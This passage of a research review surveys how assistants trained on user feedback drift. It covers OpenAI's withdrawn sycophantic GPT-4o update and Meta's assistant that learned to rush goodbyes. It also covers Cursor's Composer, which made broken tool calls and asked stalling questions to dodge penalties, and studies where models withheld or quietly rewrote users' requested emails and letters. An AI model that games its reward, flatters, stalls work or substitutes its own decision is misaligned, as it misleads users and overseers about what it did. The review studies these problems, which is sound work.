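The best-known case in a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

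Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for flattery, and the results of its other behaviour tests looked good. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

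This resembles the therapy and political settings, but it is weaker evidence that ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison in which only the ratings differed. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift. It also says that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. It gives no indication that the model singled out particular users.

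OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But as with clickbait, a longer time horizon can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as making people dependent on the assistant. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. This approach does not depend on choosing the right time horizon.

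### Meta's assistant learns to say goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) isolated the effect of user ratings in a randomised test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of an assistant with 70 billion parameters. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

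| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and also tried to end conversations. Users often give a Love reaction as a parting gesture, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In some conversations, the version that gave Love reactions the most weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was still typing.

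As in the booking setting, the assistant learned to create the situation in which people rate it well, here by hurrying them towards the end of the conversation. Han and colleagues suspect that this trades long-term engagement for short-term approval. Nobody measured whether hurrying users changed what they asked for later.

Han and colleagues recommend the lower weight on user ratings as a good balance, and report visible gaming only at the higher one. By their own figures, though, more than half of the increase in goodbyes, and most or all of the drop in follow-up questions, had already happened at the lower weight, so reducing the weight made the gaming less conspicuous but did not eliminate it.

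### A coding assistant that avoids risky work

The closest commercial parallel to the booking assistant comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), a post on the company's site, explains how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' responses. Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours.

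Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, the developers discarded any example in which it called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples didn't count against it. The developers fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

This trick exploited how the company collected its data and didn't require any influence on the user, but the next one did involve the user. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to people's code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. A clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request, so each one could look reasonable by itself. The developers noticed the problem because the overall rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward to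 stop it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when users are real rather than simulated, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. It is less plausible for the booking assistant's hidden error message, or for advice whose effects appear months later. Even at Cursor, the developers found the excess questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and their post does not mention complaints from users. It also does not report whether users stopped asking for difficult edits, which would be evidence of drift.

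### Learning the habits of a simulated user

Learning from real users is slow and expensive, and an undertrained assistant may harm them. Developers therefore also train assistants on conversations with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, trains an assistant to maximise its average rating across a conversation, and in some versions the simulated user gives those ratings.

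A simulated user that is too agreeable can teach an assistant bad habits even when the simulated user's opinion doesn't affect the reward. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a small assistant to help users edit documents and solve mathematics problems. The reward depended only on how closely the document matched a target text or whether the mathematical answer was correct. They compared a simulated user that only followed a prompt with one that they had first trained on example conversations.

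| Training | Document score | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| With the prompted user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the trained user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user made the assistant worse at editing documents than before. Wang and colleagues explain that such simulated users accept wrong answers and reveal the correct ones too early, and that the assistant learns to exploit this. Leaked answers seem the more likely problem, because under their reward calculation a simulated user's approval would not have improved the final score. They describe the better simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but they trained it on conversations from a larger language model, so the experiment does not establish how either assistant would do with people.

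If that explanation is right, replacing ratings with an objective test of success does not stop an assistant from exploiting a simulated user, because the user's replies still affect whether it succeeds. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for training assistants on tasks such as handling bookings and insurance claims, also allows this. It rewards the assistant for making the right changes to a database, but a simulated user makes the requests and can end the conversation.

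Behavior that an assistant learns from a simulated user may not work on people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model trained on messages real people had written to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations and supplied the rewards. Then 283 people compared the assistants. The one trained with the role-player had earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58% of the time.

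This is another reason for caution about Williams and colleagues' experiments, in which a role-playing model supplied the ratings. Their assistants may have learned to please that model in ways that would leave many people unmoved or annoyed. But an assistant that encourages a gambler to steal can do harm even if the gambler gives it a thumbs-down.

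## What regular use of assistants does to attitudes, reliance and later choices

Only studies of people can show whether an assistant's influence lasts. In most of these studies, the researchers chose how the assistant would behave, so the results can show how that behaviour affects people but not whether training would produce it.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

An autocomplete tool can change what people think as well as what they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions for what to write next always favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed opinions closer to that side.

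*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. In the second, which used GPT-4, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, and found that the opinions of people with the assistant had changed since then, while those of the control group had not.

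Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, about 30% of people with the auto-complete tool accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. Because these people chose to ignore the suggestions, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than the main comparison, but it suggests that seeing the text can be enough to shift opinions. People who read the AI's arguments as a list shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. Writers may infer their opinions from what they have just written, adjust their opinions to match it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. The experiments could not separate these explanations.

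Most participants did not notice the bias, and roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which most participants also missed the bias.

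People who come to agree with an assistant will presumably accept more of its later suggestions, which would make them easier to serve. But the researchers measured only short-term changes in opinion, not whether people later accepted more suggestions. The researchers also chose which way to shift opinions. A commercial tool could have an unintended slant and shift its users' opinions without gaining anything.

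### Values that shifted for one task

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes living in the current one. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing advice on the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations.

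The main score compares personal values with social ones:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers goals such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each group's weight is the number of questions about it. Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating across the questionnaire, so the score reflects priorities rather than a general habit of giving high ratings.

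The score rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that read the fixed text (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of that narrowing came from the comparison group, whose score rose by 0.11. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, which took them only part of the way back to where they began.

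This change does not amount to drift. It faded within one short task, and there is no obvious reason why people who care more about achievement would be easier for a chatbot to help. Rahman and colleagues also did not find that participants' value rankings or advice became more alike. They suspect that the shift reflects the Western outlook that other researchers have found in language models, but they did not test this. The conversations took 3.7 minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so extra time spent thinking may account for some of the effect.

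Other conversations have had longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. They also cite work in which long conversations with language models durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Lasting influence is therefore possible and sometimes beneficial, but in these examples somebody had set out to persuade.

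### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial of people's habits, run at Google DeepMind. The researchers analysed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept no information between sessions, the memory version received summaries of earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

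The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. The first column of figures shows the control group's average change with each additional session.

| Outcome | Change per session | Memory against control | Survey against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Readiness to take its advice | +0.08 | −0.35 in session one | −0.41 in session one |
| Self-rated depth of disclosure | +0.12 | −0.12 in session one | +0.01 in session one |
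| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Measured once | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Measured before and after | −0.08 | −0.07 |

For questions that people answered every day, these figures look larger than ordinary standardised effects because the researchers divided by the variation that remained after their model accounted for stable differences between people.

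Repeated use raised closeness more than personalisation did. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The survey group's average was 0.06 points above the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. Closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot kept information about users from one day to the next. People also came to see all three versions as more competent and more useful.

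But the trial randomised only personalisation. Every group had five sessions with the chatbot, so the evidence about exposure comes from comparing the same people before and after. Some of the rise may have come from getting used to the procedure, or from spending a week thinking about relationships. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out before the last session, and they may have liked the chatbot least.

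To test reliance, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to judge an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. Personalisation did not make people accept significantly more impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept more plausible ones, which is not a fault, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

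Memory had a more noticeable effect on how much people revealed. The number of personal disclosures in participants' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The memory group did not rate its conversations as any more intimate, so people may disclose more without realising it.

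Comfort with human advisers is the outcome most relevant to later choices. After five days, participants felt more comfortable taking a problem to a chatbot than to a friend (by 0.62 standard deviations), a subject expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but held steady for friends and experts in the survey group. The survey group ended 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable with experts than the control group. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, which makes it a poorer substitute for a friend. The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't establish that using a chatbot caused the fall. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, and it implies that a product's design can affect whether people keep asking other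 people.

### Where people take their problems

A person who starts bringing personal troubles to an assistant changes the mix of requests it receives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, randomly assigning them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later reported whether these people would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

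| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Own choice | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the contrast between them is good evidence that what people talked about changed their preferences, and that using a chatbot was not enough by itself. Shi and colleagues explain the result as *path dependence*, in which earlier choices make some later ones more likely. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague, and gets a warm reply. They now think better of AI as a source of comfort and are more likely to return to it for that. Nobody in the trial had instructed ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter, so this shift can happen without a chatbot designed for companionship.

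This result comes closest so far to showing a drift toward easily served requests, since people became more inclined to bring a kind of request they felt the assistant handled well. They may also have just been learning what the tool could do. Participants reported a preference, but nobody checked where they took their next problem or whether the preference lasted beyond the month. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot users barely changed what they asked for over six months, which is a reason not to assume that such preferences change behaviour.

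The trial's other outcomes were mixed. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At average levels of use, people who spoke to it by voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage disappeared with heavy use. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising fell slightly. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, these changes might reflect holidays or the season. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk more.

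### Agreement that competes with friends

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether flattery contributes to this shift. They instructed GPT-4o to affirm the user's views, stay neutral or challenge them. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 Americans either held 12 conversations with one version over three weeks or used no AI for the study. The conversations were about doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

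People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming version than with the neutral version, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Users of the affirming version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them.

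People liked the affirming chatbot because it made them feel supported and understood, not because it gave better information. In a separate study of 391 people, it scored higher than the neutral version on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on making people feel valued (0.73), but not on practical advice or new perspectives. When another 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

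These studies show a direction of change, which the value experiment did not. People moved toward an assistant because it flattered them, and an assistant can flatter on any topic without knowing more or reasoning better. The researchers instructed the assistant to flatter, but the last study shows that many people will choose flattery freely. A developer who trains on such choices would reward more of it, as happened with thumbs-up ratings. The effects were small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they grow or level off. The neutral version was also somewhat artificial, because a second call to the model removed any leftover praise from its replies.

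After a few minutes, people may choose an assistant that they would not enjoy after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, for example through humour, claims of feelings and shows of personal interest. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

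In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. But over the month they relied on these versions slightly more (by 2.7 points) and felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points), and the difference in sadness grew. A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later, and users would still become more attached.

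Both appeal and attachment peaked in moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics relied on it 7.2 points more than those assigned to politics, and in the fourth week the difference was 10.1 points. This fits the finding that personal conversations changed where people would seek support. Remembering earlier chats did not affect the chatbot's appeal, much as in the Google DeepMind trial. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks, so the added reliance did not reflect any measured improvement in wellbeing.

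### When the assistant holds on to an earlier version of the user

An assistant can also make it harder for people to change their minds. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases in which an assistant's picture of a user, built from what they said or did before, overrides their current request without their permission. This is nearly the reverse of flattery, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now. Such an assistant resembles a system trained on a person's initial preferences, although Yang's studies don't show that training rewarded the behaviour.

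For the first of three studies, Yang searched online forums and app reviews and kept 118 reports of related behaviour. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and refused. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. The assistant declined when the programmer later asked for some, and the programmer was delighted. Yang does not count this as lock-in, because the user had asked for the rule. The case is a real example of a wish about one's own future wishes, which Carroll and colleagues could not express directly. Such reports can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

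The second study tried to reproduce it in six models. Each model held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course, for instance by asking for an email offering Alex the job back after defending the removal. The models wrote a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. When five of these models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote a usable message every time.

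Of the 197 delivered messages, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, most often an apology or conciliatory wording. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 runs. It withheld the email in 45 runs, and in the other 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public.

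The conversation history clearly affected the models' behaviour, but this doesn't prove that they were relying on a fixed view of the user. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a careful human assistant might also ask about a sudden change in a serious decision. Rewriting the decision in the email is harder to defend, because the user may not notice. Models differed widely on the same test, which suggests that developers' choices affect the behaviour, though the study doesn't identify which ones.

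The third study measured how such behaviour affects people. In an imaginary investment task, 360 participants wrote a letter with an AI assistant to promote a startup. After a major investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written six replies for the assistant in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one.

| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
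|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

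When the assistant substituted a different letter, almost as many people sent a letter as when it complied, but most of them sent one that stated the wrong decision. They rated this assistant as questioning their choice about as much as the compliant one did (2.57 against 2.52 out of 7). Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

The other 34 said that they now wanted to suspend. Some may have changed their minds before sending the letter, and others may have adjusted their answer to fit what they had done. The scenario itself also left people undecided, because 43% of those with the compliant assistant said at the end that they preferred suspension. The money was imaginary and participants could not edit the letter themselves, so 75% is a poor estimate of how many people would send a real letter. Yang tested only history within a single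 conversation. It is unknown whether memory stored between conversations has the same effect, although one student in the public reports described an assistant that refused a request from a long-standing account and answered it in detail when the student was signed out.

In the investment task, the assistant kept people near a position they had already taken. This did not move them toward work the assistant does better, since a suspension letter is no easier to write than a cancellation. It could still make them easier to serve over time, because stored information about a person stays accurate as long as they don't change, but no experiment has tested this. One possible remedy is for the assistant to ask permission before raising the past. When it did, the decision stayed with the user, and 37 of the 61 people who got the offer chose to hear the assistant's view. But far fewer people in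 that group sent the letter they had asked for than in the group whose assistant simply wrote it.

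## How workplaces, software and websites are rearranged to suit AI systems

A user's surroundings can also drift, even if what the user wants doesn't change. A programmer may pick a language because the assistant writes it well, and a publisher may add a copy of each page for machines to read. Such changes can last long after a conversation ends, and they affect people who had no say in them.

### Organisms that alter their own surroundings

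Biologists study a similar process called *niche construction*. Fogarty (2024), in *Niche Construction*, defines it as organisms modifying their environments and so altering the natural selection they face. Earthworms, a common example, dry out easily, but their burrowing and mucus keep the surrounding soil moist. They have changed the soil to suit their bodies more than they have adapted to it.

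In 1983 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin objected to the usual view that species adapt to an environment that already exists. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman later used mathematical models to show that feedback between species and the environments they alter can change the pace of evolution and even let otherwise harmful genes spread. Learned behaviour can also start this process. In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown give the example of dairy farming, which spread before the genes that let adults digest milk. Once people kept cattle, selection favoured those who could drink the milk.

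AI systems loosely fit this pattern. Suppose a firm adopts an assistant, rewrites its manuals so that the assistant can handle them reliably, and later judges rival assistants partly by how well they handle those manuals. The rewritten manuals then affect which assistant the firm chooses. Such changes can also outlast the assistant, because code written with one model may end up in the training data for the next.

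People do most of the rearranging around AI, for their own reasons, whereas a beaver builds its own dam. The selection is commercial, so it depends on price and marketing as well as fit. *Technology Design for Epistemic Niche Construction in the AI Era* treats people as the builders, who make tools for thinking that then change them.

The analogy with niche construction also doesn't settle who benefits. Laland and Brown expect most niche construction to benefit the builder in the short term, though it may harm other species. If people are the builders, they should generally benefit, though not all of them. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, which applies niche construction to technology in general, argues that the harms fall on people who lack the resources to adapt.

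The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term *enveloping* for fitting the surroundings to a machine's limits. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher cannot wash dishes at a sink as a person does, so engineers built a box in which its few abilities are enough, and people learned to load it properly. Floridi worries that people will do all the adapting because they are more flexible than machines.

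Enveloping describes much of what follows better than niche construction does, because enveloping doesn't require feedback. For example, the way people stack a dishwasher isn't used to train the next one. Niche construction is the better comparison only if the rearranged surroundings shape later AI systems. Researchers have looked hardest for this effect in software.

### A loop in the choice of programming tools

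Assistants and developers are supposedly in a loop: assistants do best with tools that are common in their training data, so developers adopt those tools, and the code they write becomes training data. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, calls this a "convenience loop". InfoQ (2026) describes the full cycle, including the return of new code to training.

Good evidence supports the first link, at least in older models. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming problems to solve in each of nine languages, from Python to the rarely used Erlang and Racket. They submitted all 135,495 answers to LeetCode, the practice site that supplied the problems, which automatically checks whether programs work. The models succeeded significantly more often in mainstream languages, and their code in niche languages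 often failed to compile. Part of the gap may come from memorized solutions, because people have presumably posted far more LeetCode solutions in Python than in Racket. Gu and colleagues concede that they could not separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular languages already had.

Models also choose popular tools when nobody tells them what to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models released in 2024 or earlier. They asked each model to start five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When asked which language would be best, the models usually named one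 that they then didn't use, so ignorance of the alternatives does not fully explain the habit.

The same study looked at *libraries*, packages of ready-made code that programs can use. On 525 Python tasks, the models often used NumPy, a library for numerical work, including in 192 of the 305 tasks where the reference solution did not. Pandas, an established library for handling tables, appeared in 58% of tasks, and its newer rival Polars in none. Twist and colleagues also consider it notable that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries in total, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the reference solutions used only 34.

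### What GitHub's figures can explain

The next claim, that better assistance leads to wider adoption, rests mostly on GitHub's own data. In August 2025 TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds, became the most used language on the site. It had about 2.6 million contributors a month, some 42,000 (less than 2%) more than Python. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that TypeScript's contributors rose by 66% in a year, against 48% for Python and 25% for JavaScript. heise online's *GitHub* reports that the site gained 36 million users to reach 180 million, a rise of about 25%, so JavaScript only kept pace with the site as a whole.

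GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* gives two explanations for TypeScript's popularity. Idan Gazit, who leads the company's research team, says that a model will be better at a language it has seen more of. He also says that declared types give developers a quick way to check what an AI has written. Only the first explanation is a feedback loop, since the second would hold even if every language had the same amount of training data. GitHub sells a coding assistant, so it has a commercial interest in both. InfoQ mentions a cause unrelated to AI, which is that popular web frameworks now use TypeScript by default.

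The models' default choice of language doesn't explain TypeScript's rise well. When models in Twist and colleagues' tests could choose a language, they wrote almost everything in Python and hardly ever used TypeScript. If those defaults were steering developers, Python should have pulled ahead. Professional programmers usually specify a language, though, so the defaults may matter more to beginners.

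The results for newer projects are equally mixed. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a study of who uses *coding agents* (assistants that edit files and run programs themselves), compares the programming languages of new and older projects in its sample. A project can count under more than one language.

| Language | Share of older projects | Share of new projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
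| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Shell | 8.2% | 18.3% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Go | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Java should do well under both of GitHub's explanations, because it has declared types and an enormous stock of public code, yet its share fell by more than three-quarters. Rust has types but much less public code, and its share doubled. Shell, which is used for short scripts that tie other programs together, has no declared types, and its share more than doubled. Old and new projects differ in many ways besides AI, so the table cannot establish what caused these changes, but they do not look like a general shift toward the languages that already had the most public code.

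The last step is training models on AI-written code, which is now plentiful. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the top 1,000 projects on GitHub and classified 25% to 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted over 40% of the changes proposed on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so nobody outside them knows how much of this code they use. They can also filter it, or have models practise in any programming language whose programs a computer can run and check.

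Even if all the new code went into training, the feedback loop would continue only while more data noticeably improved the assistant's performance. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 95% of tasks in a popular programming language and 60% in a rare one. A developer using the rare language has a strong reason to switch. If the next model scores 99% and 97%, that reason nearly disappears, even though the popular language still has far more data. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so today's gap may well be smaller.

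### Signs that agents widen the choice

Some developers use more programming languages after they adopt a coding agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) tracked 5,346 people on GitHub for 28 months. It dated each person's adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by the first change that carried the agent's automatic co-author tag, and compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted it. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a person worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. People who had kept to a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists.

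About two-thirds of the rise remained when counting only changes without Claude's tag, so the agent's own output does not account for all of it. The cause is still unclear. Someone who has already decided to write a program in Rust may install Claude because they don't know the language, in which case the project explains both the Rust code and the use of Claude. Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, acknowledge this and call their result an association.

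Each person's choices can also become more varied while the group's choices become more concentrated, as happened with the simulated shoppers in Barlacchi and colleagues' work on recommenders. For example, if one programmer uses only Ruby, another only Haskell and a third only Python, and an agent helps all three add TypeScript, each now uses two languages instead of one, but all three now use TypeScript, which none of them used before. Counting the languages each person uses would show the added variety but miss the convergence on TypeScript.

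*Agentic Much?* (2026) finds that developers use agents about as much in some less common languages, such as Dart and Ruby, as in major ones, although it has little data on very rare languages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to real projects. These changes used 3,988 different outside libraries, a far wider range than the models used in Twist and colleagues' tests. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library, so the agents mostly worked with what people had already chosen. A model's habits are therefore most likely to have an effect in new projects.

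GitHub's Gazit gives a reason to expect more variety in programming languages. Few people enjoy writing Bash, the most common kind of shell script, but its use in AI-generated projects rose by 206% in a year because agents can now write it for them. Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) reports that Julia, a language for scientific computing, returned to the top 20 of an October 2026 popularity index, which also suggests more variety. Such indexes are rough, and Python remains firmly first.

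The evidence supports the start of the loop, since models favoured common tools and worked better with them. The rest is unproven, and the languages that have since grown are often not the ones that would be expected to grow if training data drove the loop.

### Files and pages written for agents

Many software projects now include an *agent configuration file* with instructions for coding agents, such as which commands run the tests and which folders to leave alone. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that new projects with such a file averaged eight times as many saved changes as those without one. GitHub warns that this is only a correlation. Busy teams have more reason to write the file, and agents produce many small changes whether or not those changes are useful.

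Rojas describes developers who spend more of their time directing agents and checking the results. Changes begun by agents touch more than one file in 87% of cases, compared with 79% for other changes, which leaves reviewers with more to read. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths advises managers to write down their design decisions and publish template projects, because AI tools copy whatever structure they find. Griffiths also tells people who create programming languages that support for AI "can't be an afterthought". This official advice is a form of enveloping, though much of it, such as keeping clear notes and consistent folders, would help a new human colleague just as well.

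Websites have also begun to adapt to AI systems. The Linux news site It's FOSS publishes a plain-text copy of its articles alongside the ordinary page. The copy of *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (Rudra, 2025) opens with a pointer to llms.txt, a file that lists the site's other pages and follows a proposed convention for making sites easier for language models to use. An extra copy does not make the site worse for human readers, but they would be worse off if publishers began to write the article itself for machines or dropped features that agents cannot operate. Counting llms.txt files would not show whether publishers had done either.

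### Words that pass from models to people

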